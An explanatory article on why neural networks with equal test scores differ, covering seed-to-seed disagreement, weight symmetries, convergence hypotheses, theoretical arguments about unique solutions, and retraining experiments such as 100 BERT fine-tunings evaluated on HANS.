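# Persistent differences among equally capable neural networks

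## What it means for equally capable networks to differ

In the study of neural networks, an idiosyncrasy is a difference between networks that does not show up in their scores on a shared task. Two image classifiers can both label 94% of a set of photographs correctly but get different photographs wrong, or reach the same labels by different internal steps. Convergence is the opposite tendency, in which separately trained networks become alike in their behaviour or internals. Researchers have found evidence of both, but disagree about whether the differences fade as networks grow more capable.

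A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as an image or a stretch of text, passes through a series of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer and applies a simple fixed function to it. The result is the neuron's activation. Training starts from random weights. A training program feeds the network batches of examples, computes the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Developers then test the network on examples they held back from training. The share it gets right is its test accuracy, the most common kind of test score. The held-back examples usually come from the same source as the training data, which makes them in-distribution.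 Inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution.

Training involves several random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the examples. A seed is the number that fixes these choices, and a run is one complete training session using a fixed recipe (architecture, data, settings) and one seed. Changing the seed produces a different network, usually with almost the same score. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained a common type of image classifier ten times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 93.97% and varied by about a tenth of a percentage point between runs, but any two networks gave different labels to 5.72% of the test images on average.

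### What "equally capable" can mean

Two networks with equal accuracy on a test can get different questions right. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared the answers of many language models, which are networks that produce text, on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions from 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). Pairs of models with comparable accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Among models above 60% accuracy, the range was 16% to 38%. Every model received the same prompts and answered without random sampling, so random variation in wording does not explain the differences.

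Equal loss is a finer standard because it reflects how much probability a network gave to the right answer, but it is also an average. A language model's pretraining loss measures how well it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that this loss is averaged over all the tokens in all the documents, while the loss on individual documents varies. Of two models with the same average loss, one could be better at legal prose and the other at computer code. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared small language models of different sizes at equal pretraining loss on three artificial datasets. The larger models' activations were still more useful for other tasks, by 2.0% to 6.9%.

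In the loosest sense, two networks are equally capable if they score about the same on a benchmark index, which averages scores from many tests. A model that scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in law ties with one that scores 60 in mathematics and 80 in law.

In all of these cases, several different predictors are equally good when judged by the training data and the score. This is called underspecification. Bhojanapalli and colleagues call the resulting disagreement "churn", and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) gives the names "predictive multiplicity" and "the Rashomon effect".

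### Four levels of difference

Networks with equal scores can differ at four levels, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

- Answers on the training distribution: which of the in-distribution inputs each network gets right, and what it answers when it is wrong.
- Answers outside the training distribution: how each network extends what it learned to inputs of a new kind.
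- Internal computation: which features of the input a network detects, and by what steps it combines them into an answer.
- Choice among acceptable outputs: a request for a summary has any number of good answers, and networks can differ in wording, length and layout while a grader gives them all full marks.

Networks that differ at one level may look the same at another. For example, one classifier might recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. If every cow in the test set stands on grass, the two can agree on every image, but a photograph of a cow on a beach would reveal the difference.

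### The limit on disagreement

For answers on the training distribution there is a simple ceiling. Take any input on which networks A and B give different answers. The input has one correct answer, so at least one of the two networks is wrong. Every disagreement therefore falls on an input that A gets wrong or on one that B gets wrong, and the share of such inputs cannot exceed the two error rates added together:

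disagreement between A and B ≤ error rate of A + error rate of B

Two networks with 5% error each disagree on at most 10% of inputs, and they reach 10% only if they never err on the same input. Bhojanapalli and colleagues state this as a lemma. The bound also follows from the triangle inequality, which *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) uses. If error is a network's distance from the truth and disagreement is the distance between two networks, then disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. By the same reasoning, disagreement must be at least the difference between the two error rates. For equally accurate networks that minimum is zero, so accuracy alone does not determine how much they disagree.

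Measured disagreement is well below the ceiling, which is twice the error rate. The accuracies and disagreements here are Bhojanapalli and colleagues' averages for ten runs of each recipe.

| Image dataset | Accuracy | Ceiling on disagreement | Measured disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.97% | 12.1% | 5.72% |
| SVHN | 87.16% | 25.7% | 14.3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 48% | 15.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.26% | 53.5% | 26.77% |

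If two CIFAR-10 runs made errors independently, exactly one of the two networks would be wrong on about 11% of the images. The measured figure is half that, because some images are hard and the runs share many of their errors. Most label changes between runs occur on those hard images. A second run gave a different label to 2.62% of the images the first network labeled correctly and 53.82% of those it labeled incorrectly.

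The maximum possible disagreement between two models falls as their accuracy rises. Two models that are 60% accurate can disagree on up to 80% of the questions, while two that are 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20%. Some of the agreement among strong models therefore follows from their accuracy alone, and a fall in raw disagreement is weak evidence of convergence without a comparison to the fall in errors.

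Even a small disagreement between models can distort a study's result. Yang and Wang simulated a drug study in which automated annotators search patients' records for side effects. Two of the annotators were 93.6% and 93.8% accurate, so they could disagree on at most 12.6% of the records. One missed side effects mainly among patients on the new drug, the other mainly in the comparison group. The true drug effect was 1.0, but the first annotator led to an estimate of 0.37 and the second to 1.43. A third annotator, only 85% accurate but wrong at random, led to an estimate of 0.62, closer to the true value than either.

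The test score sets no such ceiling at the other levels. Outside the training distribution, the inequality still holds, but it uses the error rates on the new inputs, which equal test scores do not constrain. Two networks with 5% error on the test set and 50% error on the new inputs could disagree on every new input. The inequality does not apply to internal computation because it counts only outputs. For example, one program can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time and another can use the formula n(n+1)/2, and they will always give the same answer. Where many outputs are acceptable, the first step of the derivation fails because two different summaries can both be good.

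### Differences that do not count

Some differences between networks, such as the order of neurons within a layer, don't affect what the networks compute. Suppose a layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), where x is its input, W and b are its weights and σ is a fixed function applied to each neuron separately, and the next layer multiplies h by a matrix V. Reordering the neurons with a permutation matrix P changes W to PW, b to Pb and V to VPᵀ. The layer's activations come out in a new order, but the next layer undoes the reordering (PᵀP is the identity), so the network gives exactly the same output for every input.

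*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts these reorderings. A small network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498 of them, and ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, has 10^55109. Only the seed determines which of these equivalent versions a run ends up in. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the wider family of weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged. For instance, in a purely linear pair of layers, multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the second's by its inverse has no effect on the function, because the two matrices cancel.

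Rotation is a similar case. Rotating a layer's activations mixes its neurons together, which normally changes the network's function wherever σ acts on the neurons one by one. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, rotation can preserve the function if it is applied to the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In many designs, the only non-linear step applied directly to this vector is a rescaling by its overall size, which rotation does not change. *ARO* (2026) explains that one can rotate the residual stream, compensate in every matrix that touches it, and get exactly the same function. A direct comparison of two networks' weights, or of neuron 17 in one with neuron 17 in the other, can therefore show a large difference even when the networks compute the same function.

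Once researchers correct for these symmetries, separate runs look much closer together. Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the neurons of one image classifier to match another's and mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions. For a pair trained on CIFAR-10, the loss never rose above the level expected from the two originals. Reordering alone often fails for transformers. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) added rotations and other transformations, and found low-loss or zero-loss paths between separately trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 language models. These results are evidence that separate runs are similar, but the loss is an average, so two networks joined by such a path can still give different answers to particular inputs.

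### The case for convergence

The idea that networks converge has two well-known forms, one about their parts and one about their whole space of activations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the first, called universality, in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or combination of neurons responds to, such as a curve at a certain angle, and a circuit is a set of connected features that carry out a computation. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal, since it consisted mostly of two kinds of low-level detector, for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, found in four image classifiers. They wrote that researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" if universality held in the strongest sense, but would have to study a few important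 models one at a time if it were mostly false.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the universality claim. Strong universality holds that all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality holds that they share underlying principles, but that each network implements them with a somewhat arbitrary choice of features and circuits. They found weak universality in small networks trained on group operations, a family of algebra problems. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the terms slightly differently in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals. They apply "weak" to shared algorithms and "strong" to shared internal representations, the patterns of activation by which networks encode their inputs. They judge the weak claim better supported.

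The other form is the hypothesis in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", whatever their objective and whether they learn from pictures or text. The argument is that images and sentences both reflect the same world, so a network that must handle enough of them will end up encoding that world's structure. The bookkeeping problem doesn't apply here, because the hypothesis concerns which inputs a network treats as similar, and a rotation doesn't change that. The hypothesis also predicts that bigger, more capable models should converge more than smaller ones.

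Huh and colleagues measure the similarity of two networks by how much an input's nearest neighbours in one overlap with its nearest neighbours in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between language and vision models, the score rose with capability but reached only 0.16, and they leave open whether the remainder is noise or real difference. They also limit their argument to networks that perform many tasks, since a specialised system may do well with shortcuts. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) distinguish a modest reading, that networks arrive at a shared statistical model of their data, from a strong one, that the networks are uncovering the structure of reality itself. They argue that similarity scores cannot establish the strong reading, because showing that two networks arrange inputs alike does not settle what their internal states stand for. Even the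 modest reading is disputed, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is among the works that re-examine it.

As networks become more capable, their differences may therefore shrink at some levels but not at others. On the training distribution, rising accuracy must eventually reduce raw disagreement. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that internal representations will also converge, though networks could represent the same inputs as similar and still use different circuits to act on that information. Neither argument gives much reason to expect two assistants to develop similar writing styles.

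### Seed or recipe

The source of a difference also matters. Two training runs of the same recipe differ only by chance. Networks from two developers also differ in architecture, training data and many other deliberate choices, including the further training that teaches a language model to follow instructions.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues separated the sources of chance variation between training runs, using a smaller classifier on CIFAR-10. With nothing held fixed, two runs on an ordinary processor disagreed on 7.96% of the test images. Fixing only the starting weights reduced this to 5.74%, while fixing only the order of examples barely changed it (7.87%). Fixing both made the runs identical. On a graphics processor, the usual hardware for training, even a seed does not fully determine a run. Fixing both the weights and the order still left 3.7% disagreement, because the hardware's arithmetic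 is not perfectly repeatable and the weights drifted apart within 100 steps.

The difference between two runs of the same recipe serves as a baseline, and only the part of a difference that exceeds it can be attributed to the recipe. Yang and Wang's figure of 16–38% for the stronger language models has no such baseline, because the comparison includes no second run of any of them. The figure shows that the choice of model matters, but not how much of the disagreement would have come from changing the seed alone.

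## Theoretical arguments for and against a single solution

If a hard task has only one good solution, all capable networks must reach it, whatever their seed or training recipe. If it has several, chance can still determine which one a network reaches, however capable the network is. No one has proved which is true of large networks. The existing results are narrower, and most of the dispute is about whether real training meets their conditions.

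### Fewer solutions to harder tasks

Cao and Yamins proposed the contravariance principle in 2024. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can do it, and the more alike any two of those networks will probably be. They wanted to explain why networks trained only to recognise objects develop activations that match recordings from the visual cortex, and why networks that are better at the task match more closely. If a hard task has few solutions, evolution and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training) may have found similar ones. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, call the original principle informal because it did not mathematically define a task's difficulty or the size of its solution set.

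Huh and colleagues build on the principle in their case for the Platonic hypothesis, and give three arguments:

- Multitask scaling: fewer internal representations are adequate for many tasks than for few, so training on more tasks and more data narrows the choice.
- Capacity: if a best internal representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, whereas two small networks may settle on different approximations.
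- Simplicity: deep networks tend towards simple fits to the data, and larger ones more strongly, so a large network won't use its extra freedom to do something needlessly complicated.

The multitask argument is close to a logical truth. If we add a task to a list, the set of networks that perform every task on the list to some fixed standard can lose members but never gain any.

Adding tasks can shrink the set of possible solutions without reducing it to one. Consider the numbers from −1 to 1. Requiring x² ≥ 0.81 leaves two short intervals, one at each end, and requiring x² = 1 leaves only −1 and 1, which are as far apart as any pair in the original set. An added task may also rule out no solutions. For example, a hundred tasks that depend only on an object's colour do not constrain how a network encodes its shape. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) attributes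 convergence to the diversity of the tasks, which together must span the space of the underlying data representation.

The capacity argument begins "Suppose there is a globally optimal representation", which assumes much of what is in question. If several representations are equally good, a larger network can express any of them. The argument is also in tension with contravariance, which compares tasks at a fixed network size. Developers use larger networks for harder tasks, and a larger network has more ways to do any given task. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) questions whether capacity alone can explain why networks look alike, since measured similarity also depends on the inputs researchers use to compare them.

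The argument for a single solution then depends mostly on simplicity. Huh and colleagues accept that two networks can fit the training data identically and still have different internals, but they suggest that a bias toward simple solutions would prevent this in large networks. The bias may come from an explicit penalty on large weights or from training itself. Either way, it favors a single solution only if one is simpler than all the others, and in some tasks several solutions are equally simple.

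Huh and colleagues do derive a unique endpoint for an idealised world. It consists of a sequence of discrete events, and every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. It does this by giving each observation a vector, and the dot product of two vectors serves as their similarity. Under mild conditions, the best possible network has

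similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

The right-hand side contains only the statistics of the events, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences learn the same similarities. Their vectors can therefore differ only by a rotation or reflection. This result assumes that events and observations match one to one, but real captions violate that assumption because they leave out most of what a picture contains. In a preliminary test, language and vision models aligned better when captions were more detailed. The derivation also covers only the kinds of observation that occur in training.

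### From matching outputs to matching internals

Yamins and Nayebi formalized contravariance as theorems. They compared two networks layer by layer, using a looser and a stricter criterion. The looser one requires that a linear map plus a shift convert one network's values at a layer into the other's. The stricter one requires individual neurons to match one for one, apart from their order and scale.

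Their measure of difficulty, m, is the fewest non-linear neurons a layer needs for a network of that architecture to reach a given loss. If two networks reach this loss and match in the looser sense at both a layer of d neurons and the next layer, then at least m of the d neurons match individually. For a layer of 100 neurons, a task that needs 80 of them guarantees at least 80 matches, while an easy task that needs five guarantees only five. The proof for one common type of neuron, which outputs max(0, z), relies on the kink at z = 0. A linear map cannot erase a kink, so the next layers can match only if both networks have their kinks in the same places.

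Another theorem applies to minimal networks, roughly those with no redundant neurons. If two such networks match loosely at the last layer, their earlier layers must match neuron by neuron, except at special weight settings that have probability zero if weights are spread evenly over all possible values.

This strong conclusion rests on a demanding assumption, that the final layers already match on every input in the data set. Equal scores do not guarantee such a match, and even networks trained with the same recipe disagree on some inputs, so the exact theorem does not apply to them. An approximate version allows a small mismatch, but its guarantee weakens as the mismatch grows. The theorems therefore allow us to infer internal agreement from output agreement, but they do not establish whether equally good networks agree in their outputs.

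Yamins and Nayebi list two assumptions that still need testing: that real networks are close to minimal, and that training does not steer them towards the exceptional settings. They expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks and suggest measuring it by pruning neurons or narrowing layers. In transformers, neuron-by-neuron matching fails for the residual stream, where rotation is harmless, but holds for components inside the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer.

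They also cite a 2025 experiment by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike across seeds, but their weights less alike. Yamins and Nayebi attribute the spread in weights to reordering, rescaling and redundant or unused neurons. Reordering and rescaling are trivial differences, but minimality rules out redundant neurons, so the experiment supports the informal principle better than it supports the theorems.

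### Very wide networks

A separate argument for convergence comes from averaging. Let N be a network's width, the number of neurons in each layer, and let its output be an average over the last hidden layer:

f(x) = (1/N) × (w₁φ(h₁) + … + w_Nφ(h_N))

Here hᵢ is the input to neuron i, φ is its fixed function and wᵢ is its output weight. Before training, the N terms are random and mostly cancel, so the output is typically about 1/√N in size and shrinks to zero as the network widens. Researchers call this scaling feature-learning scaling because they pair it with a learning rate large enough for the neurons to keep changing what they respond to, even at infinite width. In that limit, each neuron in a layer behaves like an independent draw from one probability distribution. The output depends only on averages over this distribution, which are the same for every random choice of starting weights.

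*Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) calculates how much finite-width networks deviate from the infinite-width limit. To leading order, the variance of a prediction across random initializations is proportional to 1/N, where N is the width, so making a network four times as wide halves the typical deviation. Simulations of two-layer networks in the paper showed the same scaling. The derivation meets the usual standard of rigour in physics but is not a formal proof.

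Width alone does not make the result independent of the seed. Dividing the sum by √N instead of N keeps the starting output at about the same size however wide the network is. Each weight then needs to move only slightly to fit the data, and the features hardly change, which is why researchers call this lazy training. At infinite width, training to completion on squared error gives

f_final(x) = f_start(x) + k(x) K⁻¹ (y − f_start(X))

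where X stands for the training inputs and y for their labels. K contains fixed similarities among the training inputs, and k(x) contains the similarities between them and a new input x. At a training input the starting function cancels, and the output is the correct label. At an input unlike anything in the training set, k(x) is close to zero and the random starting function survives almost intact. Two infinitely wide lazy networks can therefore both have zero training error and still differ by seed on new inputs. Bordelon and Pehlevan subtract the starting function when they analyse this regime, which removes that source of difference.

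Feature-learning networks of realistic width can come close to their infinite-width limit. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained networks of many widths and compared their losses, internals and predictions on individual test inputs. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, networks only 128 channels wide behaved much like the widest ones for a full pass through the data. Similar agreement required a width of about 512 for four passes through ImageNet, and about 4,000 for one pass by a transformer through Wikipedia text.

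On the harder tasks, the agreement weakened as training continued, first in the narrower networks. Late in training, the loss still approached a limit as width N grew, but the rate varied by task and clearly differed from 1/N. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removed the variation between seeds, but the average performed worse than a single wide network. Narrow networks therefore differ from wide ones systematically as well as by chance.

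Repeating the data caused other departures. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many passes over 200,000 images, performance on the training images did not stabilize as width increased, although test performance did. When they used a smaller set with half the labels made noisy, the test performance of individual networks also varied considerably.

The amount of data also complicates the 1/N law. In a simple linear model that Bordelon and Pehlevan solved, the variance in the training error grew as P/N, where P is the number of training examples, and the approximation broke down once P was comparable to N. In their experiments with CIFAR-10 image classifiers, wider networks varied less between seeds at equal training accuracy, but more at equal training time because they learned faster.

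The wide-network argument holds the architecture, the data and the length of training fixed while width grows. Developers usually increase training time along with width, and Vyas and colleagues make no claim about that case. The argument supports a single solution only within a given training recipe, because a different architecture can have a different limit. It also covers only the variation that comes from the starting weights. The order of the examples also varies by chance, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues' runs still disagreed when they shared their starting weights. Measuring how much variation remains as language models grow requires experiments that retrain them from several seeds.

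### Two cues that always agree

The main argument against a single solution is underspecification, and a network with two weights is enough to show it. Each input has two cues, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, like the shape of a cow and the grass around it. The label y is also +1 or −1. The network computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers with the sign of s. In every training example both cues equal the label, so the score is y(w₁ + w₂), and a standard loss for this kind of problem becomes

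loss = log(1 + e^−(w₁ + w₂))

The loss depends on the two weights only through their sum, so its slope is the same in both. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds the same amount to each weight, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value.

Now suppose one run starts at (0.3, −0.1) and another at (−0.1, 0.3). Both sums are 0.2, so both runs already classify every training example correctly, and training only makes them more confident. By the time the sums reach 4, the weights are (2.2, 1.8) and (1.8, 2.2). The two runs have had the same loss at every step, but they give opposite answers whenever the cues conflict. For x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1, the first computes a score of 0.4 and predicts +1, while the second computes −0.4 and predicts −1.

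Adding a million more examples with matching cues produces the same slope as the first one and leaves the difference between the weights unchanged. A single example in which the cues differ can be enough to make both runs follow the same cue. Suppose that the label for x₁ = +1, x₂ = −1 is +1. Training on this example raises w₁ and lowers w₂. With a step size of 0.5, one step moves the second run's difference from −0.4 to about +0.2, after which both runs follow the first cue. The main limit on the multitask argument is therefore that a new task narrows the choice between two solutions only if it includes inputs on which they differ. Researchers use such inputs in stress tests to look for hidden differences in real networks.

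The example also shows the limits of simplicity and width. A penalty on large weights slightly shrinks the difference between each run's two weights at every step, so both runs drift towards equal weights, the simplest solution by that measure. But the difference keeps its sign, so the runs still give opposite answers when the cues conflict. Greater width has a similar effect because it makes the random start smaller. With starts of (0.03, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.03), the scores when the cues conflict are 0.04 and −0.04. Their variance is a hundred times smaller than before but the labels are still opposite, so near a tie, networks' scores can converge while their answers still differ.

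Exact ties between cues are presumably rare in real data. If one cue is stronger, its weight grows faster in every run, and this advantage can eventually outweigh the random start. The runs then all rely on the same cue, though it may be the wrong one.

### When disagreement equals error

Theory is more informative about how much runs should disagree when the inputs resemble the training data. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the disagreement rate is usually close to the error rate, which is about half the maximum possible disagreement. They trained 100 image classifiers in each of four settings, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

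| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of examples | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Jiang and colleagues proved that the rate at which two runs disagree equals the error rate, on average over runs, if the collection of runs is calibrated. With two classes, "cat" and "dog", calibration means that among the inputs that a share q of the runs label "cat", a share q are cats. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q), since either can be the one that answers "cat". A run is wrong on a cat with probability 1 − q and on a dog with probability q. Cats make up a share q of these inputs, so the error rate is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which also equals 2q(1 − q). If 80% of the runs answer "cat", both rates are 32%.

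Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that disagreement between runs roughly matched the error rate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, as expected under calibration. On ImageNet, disagreement was well below the error rate, so those runs shared more of their mistakes than expected under calibration.

Where the equality holds, halving the error also halves the disagreement, so the ratio of disagreement to error stays the same as networks become more accurate.

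*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) showed that the theorem adds little to its assumption of calibration. Disagreement between runs is the error rate predicted by the runs taken together, and calibration in this strong sense means, almost by definition, that the prediction is correct. The paper also found that calibration gets worse as runs disagree more, even on familiar kinds of input. Checking calibration on new data requires the correct labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this circularity.

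Calibration can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on one of four kinds of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on all four. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality roughly held for most combinations of training and test images. It failed for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

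In the two-cue example, suppose the true label always follows the first cue. If each run is equally likely to follow either cue, depending on its random start, then error and disagreement between runs both average 50% on inputs where the cues conflict, although any two runs disagree on either all of these inputs or none. If every run follows the second cue, the runs never disagree, but they get all of these inputs wrong.

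### Differences at the limits of adaptation

A much older argument, from Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996; first published in 1969), suggests where differences should appear. Simon separates a system's inner environment, its parts and their organisation, from the outer environment in which it works. If a system is well adapted to its goal, an observer can predict its behaviour from the goal and the outer environment, with little knowledge of the inner one. For example, a clock driven by weights and one driven by a battery both show the right time.

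A system's internal structure becomes visible when the system reaches the limits of its ability to adapt. Overloading a bridge reveals the strength of its materials, whereas under an ordinary load we learn only that it is a level surface for vehicles. Simon makes the same point about an electric motor that has to reverse direction faster than it can.

Applied to neural networks, this predicts that two capable networks will behave alike on inputs they handle well and differently on those they handle badly. Image classifiers fit the prediction, since the labels that change between runs are mostly those of hard images. As networks become more capable, the differences should move to harder inputs, disappearing from an old test and reappearing on a more difficult one. A falling rate of disagreement on a fixed test might therefore only mean that the test has become too easy to reveal the differences.

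Simon's view gives less reason than contravariance does to expect networks' internals to converge. His examples include a device that counts to a thousand, which an engineer can build from a notched wheel or ten electrical switches. The two accounts are compatible because Yamins and Nayebi compare networks that are made of the same kind of parts and have few more than they need, while Simon allows any parts. Networks from different developers lie between these cases.

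Simon's limits are limits of ability, whereas the two-cue network's training never required it to choose between the cues. An input with conflicting cues is no harder to process than any other, and either run could have learned to follow either cue. Similarly, a language model can write a summary in many equally good forms. Greater ability does not remove these differences, because the task does not determine which answer to give.

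## Retraining experiments: same test score, different generalization

To find differences that test scores don't show, researchers can train a model several times with the same recipe but different random seeds, check that the scores match, and then test every run on a new kind of input. The best-known early experiment of this type used BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words in large amounts of text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT (continued its training on a narrower task) 100 times.

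### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same training examples. They differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the examples.

The task was natural language inference. A network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails (implies) the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". The training examples came from MNLI, a large public collection of such pairs.

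All 100 BERT runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs. Every run was right about 6,526 of the pairs and every run was wrong about 526, though some of those 526 arguably have the wrong label in the data. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs and disagreed on 6.9%, which is less than half the error rate of about 16%. In Jiang and colleagues' image classifiers, disagreement roughly equalled the error rate, so the BERT runs were unusually alike by this measure.

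McCoy and colleagues then tested the same runs on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. In MNLI, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words usually follows from it, so a network can do well with the lexical-overlap heuristic, which answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. In one HANS pair, the premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctor". The heuristic answers "entailment" because the words are identical, but the premise does not imply the hypothesis.

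HANS also covers two narrower heuristics. The subsequence heuristic accepts any unbroken string of words from the premise, and the constituent heuristic accepts any complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. For each heuristic, HANS includes pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the 100 runs.

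| Heuristic | Pairs where it gives the right answer | Pairs where it gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 93–98% | 5–55% |
| Subsequence | 98–100% | 1–14% |
| Constituent | 96–100% | 3–24% |

Five of the six categories varied fairly little, and most of the spread came from a few sentence constructions. On subject-object swaps like the doctor and the lawyer, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across runs, with a mean of 19%. On lexical-overlap pairs with a prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors"), it ranged from 4% to 76%. Accuracy varied almost as much, from 14% to 70%, on one construction in the constituent category, in which a sentence like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" does not imply that the senators ran.

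All the runs failed on some other constructions. No run got more than 4% of the passive sentences right. In one example, the doctor stops the student in the premise, and the student stops the doctor in the hypothesis. Failures that every run shares reflect the training recipe, so only the differences between runs are idiosyncrasies of individual networks.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many local minima, which are weight settings that no small change can improve, and that nothing in training favors one over another. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined this idea using the same 100 networks. Like Ainsworth and colleagues, they mixed the weights of two runs in varying proportions, and they measured the loss on MNLI. The loss stayed low for all mixtures of runs with similar HANS results, but it rose for intermediate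 mixtures of runs with very different results. The runs fell into two clusters. Runs in the smaller cluster tended to rely on lexical overlap, while those in the larger cluster mostly avoided that shortcut but were more prone to the constituent heuristic.

More training does not necessarily merge such clusters. On a related task, deciding whether two questions are duplicates, Juneja and colleagues found that runs near the boundary between clusters sometimes drifted into the larger one, while runs near the centre of either cluster became more entrenched there. The two MNLI clusters are not perfectly matched in ability, since their distributions of MNLI scores differ, although all 100 scores lie within 1.2 percentage points of each other.

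### Stress tests in vision, medicine and language

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern in several fields, since BERT might have been an unusual case. They trained models repeatedly with each recipe and applied stress tests to runs with similar scores on the ordinary test. They looked for a wide spread in stress-test results between runs, because a drop in accuracy shared by all runs can have another cause, such as training data in which the wrong feature predicts the label.

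The image experiments used 50 ResNet-50 classifiers, each trained from scratch on ImageNet, and 30 separately fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on a much bigger image collection. The stress tests were ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, and corrupted versions of the ImageNet test photographs. The table gives mean accuracy ± the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

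| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

Scores varied between runs roughly ten times as much on several corruptions as on ordinary images, and a run's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on corrupted ones. Pairs of ResNet-50 runs also disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images, but the error rate tripled too, from 24.1% to 74.1%. Disagreement therefore stayed at about two thirds of the error rate on both sets, which weakens the increase as evidence that the runs generalize differently.

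D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The ten runs varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on those from the four familiar types. Two of the runs gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the familiar types, but their estimates for the new type differed markedly.

D'Amour and colleagues also studied a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the hospital records of 703,782 patients. Doctors usually order routine blood tests in the morning and extra tests when a patient needs closer watching, so the timing of a test carries information about risk. A network can use this timing instead of the patient's physiology. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network designs. The versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61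 on the main performance measure. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread further apart. Two versions that differed only in their seed each changed many of their decisions on the altered data, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

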